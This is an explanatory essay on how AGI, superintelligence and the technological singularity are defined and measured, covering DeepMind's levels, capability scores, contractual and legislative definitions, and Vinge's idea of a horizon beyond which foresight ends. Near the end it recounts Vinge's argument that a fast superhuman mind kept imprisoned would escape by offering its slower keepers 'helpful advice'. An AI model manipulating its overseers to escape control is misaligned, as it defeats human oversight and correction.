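# AGI, Superintelligence and the Singularity: Properties of a Machine and the Limit of Human Foresight

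## What the three words are used to describe

Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the singularity are terms for possible outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI) research. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The singularity, in the sense that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized, is the point beyond which people cannot foresee events because minds greater than theirs exist.

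People dispute all three definitions. With AGI, they disagree mostly about how many tasks the machine has to manage and which people it has to match. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. With superintelligence, the problem is how to measure it. Eden (2016) argues in *The Singularity Controversy* that IQ scores would lose their meaning for minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

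"Singularity" has the least consistent meaning of the three. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, ranging from accelerating technical change to progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any writers think plausible. Sandberg also observed that Vinge's essay uses several of them at once. The two that matter most here are the horizon sense, in which people can no longer foresee what will happen, and the growth sense, in which intelligence, technology or output undergoes runaway growth, whether or not anyone foresees it.

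Confusing them has consequences. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself and set off rapid progress, which is a version of the growth sense. Altman added that the result would be "hugely positive". That prediction is consistent with the growth sense but would be odd in the horizon sense, because a person who has entered a time that nobody can foresee has little basis for saying how it will turn out.

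### A property of a machine, a limit on an observer

"This system is an AGI" ascribes a property to a system, and people check it by testing the system. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, propose that examiners give the same unseen tasks to the machine and to a broad sample of adults, then report what share of the sample the machine outperforms. The verdict depends on the pass mark and on what is included in the system, since a model with tools will score higher than the same model alone. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent on being handed a calculator. But once the examiners have settled both matters, a result such as "the machine outperforms 60% of the sample" is equally true for the machine's designer and for someone who has never heard of it.

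"Nobody can foresee the future after 2035" is a claim about an observer, a date and a set of questions, not about the future or the technology alone. It gives the date but leaves the observer and the questions unspecified. Both matter. An astronomer can predict the minute of a solar eclipse a century ahead but not whether clouds will hide it. An engineer who has seen an unreleased AI model work may forecast next year's test scores well, while a newspaper reader can only guess at them. An observer's prediction horizon for a set of questions is the date beyond which their forecasts are no better than an uninformed guess. The claim about 2035 can therefore be true for one person and false for another, or true for someone in 2026 and false for the same person in 2034.

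Examining a machine, however thoroughly, cannot settle a claim of this second form without also checking how well forecasters' predictions turn out. The singularity in the horizon sense includes a claim about the cause, which is that a greater mind made the future unpredictable. If a great war made everyone's forecasts unreliable for a decade, that would be a prediction horizon but not a singularity, because no such mind caused it.

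### What counts as a forecast

Here, a forecast is a probability stated before the event, such as a 70% chance that a certain law passes by the end of next year. A question is forecastable for an observer if the observer's probabilities are more accurate than a baseline that represents ignorance, even if the observer is uncertain. The baseline can be equal odds on every outcome or the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past.

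The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities given as answers to yes-or-no questions. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A person who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. If another person says 80% every time and the answer is yes in 80% of the cases, their average score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. That is much better than the score for equal odds, even though they leaned the wrong way on one question in five.

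Beating the base rate is harder. If such events have always happened 80% of the time, anyone who knows that figure will also score 0.16, and the forecaster has added nothing. To improve on the base rate, the forecaster must distinguish the likelier cases from the less likely ones. If the forecaster says 95% for half of them and 65% for the other half, and is right about those frequencies, the score falls to about 0.14. A prediction horizon is the point at which such gains shrink to zero. A forecaster can be unsure, or occasionally surprised, and still be well short of that point.

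Many forecasts about AI are also conditional. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI by type, separate plain forecasts from scenarios. Alan Turing's expectation that a machine would pass his test of human-like conversation by 2000 is a plain forecast. A scenario makes a conditional claim, such as that mass unemployment will follow if people build a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Nobody can check such a claim until its condition is met. The distinction matters for any claim about lost foresight, because a person can be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive but quite good at predicting its effect on wages, or the reverse.

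### Singularities and horizons in mathematics and physics

The word "singularity" was borrowed from the exact sciences, and this has caused some confusion. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. The absolute value of x does have a value at zero, but its graph turns a sharp corner there and so has no slope at that point.

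The first example starts to resemble the technological story when its variable is time. Suppose a quantity follows 1/(T − t), where t is the current time in years and T is a fixed year. The quantity is 0.1 when T is ten years away, 1 when T is one year away, and about 365 when T is one day away. At T it is infinite. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate T, and the quantity's value at any time before T, long in advance. A mathematical singularity therefore doesn't prevent prediction up to the point where it occurs.

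A technological singularity does not have to involve an actual infinity. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that it must, and to dismiss the idea as unphysical. A formula that goes to infinity can still fit growth well until some factor it leaves out takes over.

In physics, a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime itself, as described by general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists have no fully satisfactory definition. The most widely accepted criterion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), is that spacetime contains paths that end, so a traveller on one would run out of spacetime after a finite time. The familiar case is the centre of a black hole, where the theory predicts infinite density. NASA leaves open whether such a point physically exists, and adds that the prediction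 may only mark the limits of relativity.

The event horizon, by contrast, is the surface around the centre at which light just fails to escape. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* explains that no information about what happens inside can reach an outside observer. The physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined the term in 1956, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Conditions at the horizon need not be extreme. A ball of water at ordinary density, with about 200 million times the mass of the sun, would lie inside its own event horizon.

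What people see at the horizon depends on where they are. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who falls in while flashing a light at every tick of her watch. To a distant observer, the flashes arrive further and further apart, and the one she sends as she crosses never arrives. She notices nothing unusual, and she could not tell from any measurement made on the spot that she had crossed.

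Eden uses the event horizon, rather than the singularity at the centre, to explain why people could not foresee what follows superintelligence. They cannot see past it, just as they cannot see into a black hole from outside. The comparison correctly captures the dependence on an observer, but it is weaker on prediction. An event horizon blocks observation, yet physicists can still use relativity to work out what happens to the woman with the watch. Nobody can observe the future either, with or without superintelligence, so all forecasting is inference from what people already know. Inference fails at the centre of a black hole because relativity breaks down there. The usual talk of a singularity therefore combines the horizon's limit on observation with the failure of theory at the centre.

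A future date also differs from an event horizon because people reach it by living until it comes, whereas an outsider can never learn anything from behind the horizon, however long they wait. Even so, an outsider can learn a few things about a black hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mass, electric charge and angular momentum (spin) completely describe a settled black hole, and astronomers can in principle measure all three from outside.

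### Where the words came from

The link between singular points and failed prediction is older than computers. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", where prediction "becomes impossible". He compared them to a watershed, where an imperceptible nudge determines which of two valleys something ends up in. Prediction fails in Maxwell's case because of instability, not because greater minds are involved.

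Most histories start with a remark by John von Neumann that survives only at second hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. This wording is Ulam's summary, although he quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before it. He gives no date for the conversation.

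It does not mention machines or foresight. Saying that a way of life will end is different from saying that nobody can tell what comes next. For example, a farmer who is about to lose the farm may know exactly which reservoir will cover it.

The adjective "essential" might suggest a further, mathematical meaning. Near an essential singularity, a function does not approach any value, finite or infinite, and it takes on almost every possible value again and again. That would be a fair description of a future that defeats extrapolation, and both men knew the technical meaning. But Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, when sending him a first draft of the article, that it was "written in haste", so it would be unwise to base a theory on one word of a paraphrase.

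The next page of the obituary has better evidence, about von Neumann as a forecaster. Ulam writes that an immense knowledge of history shaped von Neumann's view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical procedure for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam calls most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but it did not come. The same habits of mind had produced good forecasts on one set of questions and bad ones on another. It was Vinge (1993) who tied the loss of foresight to minds greater than human, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, with its image of an "opaque wall across the future".

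Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for a better one, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like the phrase, and remarked that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, but he used it because he had found nothing better. Legg, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, dates his suggestion there to 2001. Peter Voss, another AI developer, gave a slightly different account in an interview with Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together.

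Some years later Goertzel learned that Gubrud (1997) had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and to do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious. Gubrud cared whether they could take over from people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle, which is a property of a machine that one could test for.

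The same paper also discusses the singularity, but describes it in terms of what people can foresee. Gubrud writes that once machines reach the human level, they may help to improve themselves and set off an explosion of intelligence, leading to "a horizon, beyond which it is impossible to see". AGI comes near the start of this sequence, and the loss of foresight comes at the end. Yet most of the paper consists of forecasts about a world that already has advanced AI or molecular manufacturing, in which rival states would rearm at great speed, fear falling behind and be tempted to strike first. Whether or not these forecasts are good, Gubrud evidently thought that a person in 1997 could make them.

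Neither definition implies that AGI must lead to superintelligence and then to the singularity. A machine could pass every test for AGI while people still forecast the next ten years about as well as they ever did. People could lose their foresight for a reason unrelated to machines, or a superintelligence could exist whose effects they foresee. Can any one of the three occur without the others?

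## Defining AGI and superintelligence by what a machine can do

A machine-centred definition of AGI is based only on a system's abilities, so people can recognize an AGI without looking at what it has done to the world. Otherwise, they could not ask whether an AGI might exist without a singularity. Examiners need no theory of how economies absorb new technology or where history is heading, and two examiners who expect opposite futures can still agree on whether a system qualifies.

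Testing a machine is also a faster way to find out whether it is an AGI than waiting for its economic effects. If a laboratory finished an AGI and kept it on an isolated computer, the staff could start testing it the same day, even though nothing outside the building would change. Effects on wages or growth might take years to appear, and economists would then have to separate them from the effects of interest rates, wars and everything else.

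### Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI is one of the most cited frameworks of this kind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set it out in a 2023 position paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which compares nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system accomplishes, so it should not require consciousness or human-like thinking. It should cover both the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It should require "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify once it has shown that it can do the work, even if nobody deploys it. The tasks used to test it should be ones that people value in real life. Finally, the definition should include stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

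The result is a grid with performance on one axis, in levels from 0 (no AI) to 5, and generality (narrow or general) on the other.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
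| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be a superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A machine's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things, including mathematics, at the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues therefore called them Emerging AGI.

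"Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the closest match to most earlier definitions of AGI, and adds that reaching it might bring rapid social change. That prediction is not part of the test for the level, so someone who expects Competent AGI to change very little can use the same grid.

The grid sets exact percentiles for performance, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks to be tested, and they hesitated to say what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are also uneven in ability and still count as generally intelligent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed a finer scale for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to having only "narrow" and "general" as options, and suggested five degrees based on how many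 kinds of task a system has mastered.

### Profiles and scores

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, provides part of the missing test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Examiners compare the machine with the range of human performance on each faculty separately, which produces a profile of ten results.

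According to Burnell and colleagues, a machine that scores below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some ordinary work. A machine above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone in the sample. Their example profiles are all of hypothetical systems, though. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better tests in other areas are public, so the questions may have been in a model's training data.

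*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and scores real systems against that standard. The score covers ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

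| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

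Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 earned all ten. On-the-spot reasoning includes four points for induction, of which GPT-5 earned two, and one for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which it did not earn. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask a model to recall their conversation from the day before. Neither model scored any points for memory storage. Graders award points by hand against descriptions of each task, using the best tests they can find, so two graders may arrive at somewhat different totals.

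Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 while forgetting everything it learns, which would severely limit what it could do, because a plain average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of means, from lenient to severe, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24% for the same answers.

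Hendrycks and colleagues still list only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so their framework has no official result for the newer systems that people argued about in 2026.

### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. In the wording that Hendrycks and colleagues adopt from it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The mathematician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms in 1965. Like the Levels of AGI, Bostrom's definition depends only on what the machine can do. It sets no date and requires no particular effect on society, so a machine could meet it whether it ran the world economy or had never been switched on.

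The requirement that a machine "greatly exceeds" humans differs slightly from level 5. For level 5, Morris and colleagues require a machine to outperform every human over a wide range of tasks, but the margin can be small. A machine that narrowly beats the world's best person at each of a thousand tasks would reach level 5. Whether it also "greatly exceeds" humans depends on the comparison. It is only slightly ahead of the champion at each task, but it is far ahead of any one person across all thousand, because no one is champion at more than a few.

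Testing is harder at this level. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the best scorer in the human sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of 500 people may score well below the best of 500,000. Examiners must also be able to mark the answers. This is easy in chess, where someone wins, and feasible with proteins, whose true shape a laboratory can determine, but much harder with a 30-year plan for a country. A superintelligence might therefore be easy to confirm in mathematics and nearly impossible to confirm in statesmanship, even though Bostrom's definition covers both.

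In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues list skills that a superintelligence might have and people lack, including "oracular abilities", the ability to make high-quality predictions from large volumes of data. Such a machine might make the future easier to predict for anyone who could consult it, and nothing in the definition implies that it would make prediction harder.

### Which people, which tasks

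Each of these measures depends on choices that somebody made beforehand. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies at least three such choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

How capable a machine seems depends on which people it is compared with, and Google DeepMind's papers have used different groups. The 2023 levels compare a machine with adults who have the skill in question. The 2026 framework compares it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A machine that drafts contracts better than half of that sample could still be worse than nearly every lawyer. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the stricter comparison because employers do not hire randomly selected people for most jobs.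 That is a good reason to use it when judging whether a machine could take over someone's work. A broad sample seems fairer for judging whether a machine has the general abilities of a human being, because most people don't have a lawyer's skills either.

The choice of tasks can change what a test measures. The Levels of AGI and the Hendrycks score both measure what a machine can already do. ARC Prize, an organization that publishes puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public also played the games for comparison.

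ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored at most 62.7% with a standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. With that software, it also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels compared. This comparison depends on the choice of baseline, which is the median among people who completed a level and leaves out anyone who gave up.

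Once somebody has made these choices, whether a machine qualifies as an AGI is still a fact about the machine. But people with different purposes will choose differently, so they can disagree about whether the same machine is an AGI.

### The dispute over whether AGI exists

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They reasoned that people regard one another as generally intelligent without demanding perfection or mastery of every field, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine. They also argued that general intelligence does not require a body or goals of one's own.

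The argument works well against anyone who treats each chatbot mistake as proof that AGI is far off. It is weaker against the Hendrycks profile, in which GPT-5 scored zero on the ability to retain information from one day to the next. Ordinary people have gaps in their abilities, but they don't have this one, and an adult who did would need constant care.

Aguilera Briones used six families of definition to test a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under the Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks battery or the ARC approach. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the sixth family does not treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from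 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date. The finding that the definitions disagree is more durable, because they will continue to disagree until machines are good enough to pass every test.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra reopened the argument over whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web (2026), but left readers to decide for themselves. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize, whose test Astra had just almost completed, called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games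 are closed worlds with fixed rules.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, analysts at the consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang's verdict, though they thought his version sounded like marketing. They also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. To their credit, they set their own criteria in August 2025, before Astra existed. But the first of their four stages, "competent AGI", does not require breadth. A system at that stage works on related tasks for days, notices gaps in its own knowledge and refines its actions, but it need only be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. The DeepMind grid classes a system confined to one domain as narrow, however good it is. Forrester's analysts and Morris and colleagues therefore mean different things by "competent AGI", and Astra could meet one definition without meeting the other.

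### Definitions by economic effect

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the economy as well as on what the system can do. Examiners can test whether it outperforms people at a given job, but the jobs that make up most of the valuable work can change. If machines make bookkeeping almost free, its share of economic value shrinks and the share of other work, perhaps nursing, grows. An unchanged machine could therefore meet the definition in one decade but not the next.

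Morris and colleagues also point out that a system usually produces economic value only when someone puts it to work, and people may choose not to for legal, ethical or social reasons. A machine that diagnoses patients better than any doctor will produce no economic value in a country that allows only licensed doctors to diagnose. If the definition requires the value to materialize, then whether the machine is an AGI depends on the laws of the country it is in.

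Even OpenAI does not always use the charter's wording. The Next Web gives the company's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work. The difference mattered in September, when Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the charter, the relevant evidence would be performance on paid work, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own tests of that performance.

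Profit is an even less reliable sign of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered counting an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent.

"Transformative AI" is defined almost entirely by its effect on society rather than by what the machine can do. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, popularized the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they changed society enough, while an AGI that stayed in the laboratory would not. Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, would expect this gap between generality and social effect. Kasirzadeh and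 Gabriel explain that generality alone does not drive change across society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

A finance ministry may well care more about transformative AI than about AGI, since tax revenue depends on what happens rather than on what a machine could do. But the term "transformative AI" doesn't help much in working out what AGI would lead to, because calling a system transformative already assumes that it changed the course of history. To ask whether AGI would upend the world or make it unpredictable, people need a definition of AGI that leaves both questions open.

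### Definitions in contracts and laws

A vague definition of AGI matters more when money depends on it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, held rights and received payments that were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early date and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to the texts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected. As late as 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed.

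Two months later, the companies abandoned the arrangement and replaced its test, which they might have disputed, with fixed dates. Under the 27 April terms, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, reads this as the end of the "until AGI" condition.

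Brockman's announcement came a little over four months after that, in September 2026. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted by the technology writer M. G. Siegler. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, but Brockman, OpenAI's president, could now say "I think we're there" without that consequence.

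Legislators cannot rely on dates as easily, because they want to regulate the machine itself. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, since a ban on finished superintelligence alone would take effect too late to prevent it. The list also brings the ban closer to covering machines that already exist. The magazine *Reason* headlined its November analysis with the claim that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI with this ability as "Recursive AI", separately from both AGI and superintelligence.

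President Trump broadened the word in an executive order of 29 September 2026, directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order changes the name but not the legal definition of AI. A federal notice about Super Intelligence may therefore concern a system with narrow abilities, such as a spam filter.

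## The singularity as the point where human foresight ends

Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity grew out of a writer's difficulty in describing the future, whereas people can define AGI and superintelligence without mentioning it.

### The wall that writers ran into

Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised with the help of a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment, but he once tried something similar, which the editor John Campbell turned down. Campbell apologized and told Vinge that he could not write such a story, adding, "Neither can anyone else." Vinge had started with a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He tells this in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*,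 in a passage quoted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

Campbell's letter is about what an author can write, and writing a superhuman genius is harder than forecasting whether one will succeed. An author who puts such a genius in a prison cell has to invent the escape plan, which should be one that no human reader would have thought of. A forecaster only has to estimate how likely the genius is to escape by a given date.

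Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His "first in-print fling at the Singularity", as he calls it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a piece of about 900 words published in *Omni* in January 1983. *The Singularity* (Wood, 2023) reprints extracts in which Vinge describes "a stone wall set across any clear view of our future". He thought something like this wall might explain why the universe seems so empty of other intelligent species. Nuclear war or plague could also explain this, but he thought technical progress did more than either to make a species' future unknowable.

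Vinge argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, in silicon or in DNA, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, apparently because the war would set technology back far enough for readers to recognize the world. Such a war would keep the future foreseeable by delaying the greater intelligences, although a great war usually makes the future harder to foresee.

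Ten years later, Vinge described the wall as opaque rather than stone in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Science-fiction writers could once set their unknowable worlds millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable "soon". First galactic empires and then even interplanetary ones had come to seem the domain of posthuman beings.

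This evidence is testimony from writers of "hard" science fiction, who are sensible people to ask because they work out the consequences of technology in detail for a living. They reported losing the ability to tell a specific and convincing story. Nobody had graded their forecasts from before and after that loss to see whether they had also stopped doing better than guessing.

Vinge's claim also varies in strength. In *True Names and Other Dangers* he writes that extrapolation breaks down and "new models must be applied", which suggests that somebody could find them. In the 1993 essay the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond it, and by 2001 he had weakened this to "in some sense unknowable". Having to discard models is very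 different from facing something unknowable. Physicists discarded their models of the atom in the 1920s and soon predicted its behaviour better than before.

### Defined by its cause, named for its effect

In his 1993 essay, Vinge writes that the "precise cause" of the coming change is the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He lists four ways this could happen. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The last route doesn't require a machine that matches human intelligence, so Vinge's singularity does not strictly require AGI.

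Vinge's singularity requires minds greater than human. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, distinguishing his idea from John von Neumann's. Without superhuman minds, he thought, people would only get a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In the 2001 interview, he took von Neumann to have meant that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, which is more than Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation contains. Vinge agreed that the future would become unknowable, but he thought the cause would be superhuman intelligence rather than advanced technology in general.

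The singularity is named for its expected effect on human foresight. Vinge told *Wired* that the event was called a singularity because nobody could know what lay beyond it. Yellow fever is also named for an effect, jaundice, but doctors now define it by the virus, and most people who catch the virus never turn yellow. By the same reasoning, if superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, a singularity could happen while people went on forecasting quite well. Vinge would then have been wrong about one effect of the event, but not about the event itself.

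Vinge uses the word "essence" a second time in the same essay. He imagines a future in which computer hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", and writes that it would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A runaway is different from a greater mind, since a laboratory could build one superhuman machine that never built a better one. Vinge expected both to arrive together, along with the loss of foresight, so he had little reason to say which of them he would drop from the definition.

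His essay gives a range of dates for superhuman intelligence, but it also says that the event that sets off the change will probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who cause it. He has one of them protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Wood treats not knowing when the change will start as a separate kind of unpredictability from not knowing what will follow. A seismologist, for example, cannot predict the day of a city's next large earthquake but can say with some confidence which buildings will fall.

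### Animals, fast minds and higher minds

In 1993 Vinge argued mainly by comparison that a greater mind would make the future unknowable. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and named the rise of humankind.

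The comparison supports the idea that greater minds do things that lesser ones can't follow. It is weaker evidence that foresight would end. Rabbits never made forecasts of the next century, so the rise of humankind had none to upset, whereas people do make such forecasts. A mind can also predict things it doesn't understand. A dog has no idea what employment is, but it may know to within a few minutes when its owner will come home from work.

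The essay's more useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of greater mind, which Vinge introduces while arguing that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being imprisoned at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a million times human speed, three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of thought.

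Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would be a mind of a higher kind. He found it hard to describe, so he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. Even a thousand years of dog life probably would not add up to any human insight, though he thought the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to have a self-awareness that grew or shrank to suit the problem. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds would no longer apply.

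A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a human but faster. An AGI that matched an ordinary adult but ran a thousand times faster would already be one. What psychologists and economists know would still apply to such a mind, but if it ran a million times faster than a human, a forecast for next year would have to allow for a million years of its thinking. A strongly superhuman mind could be unpredictable even if it were slow, because nobody has a theory of how it would think, and Vinge's claim that the singularity is a wall to foresight depends on minds of this kind.

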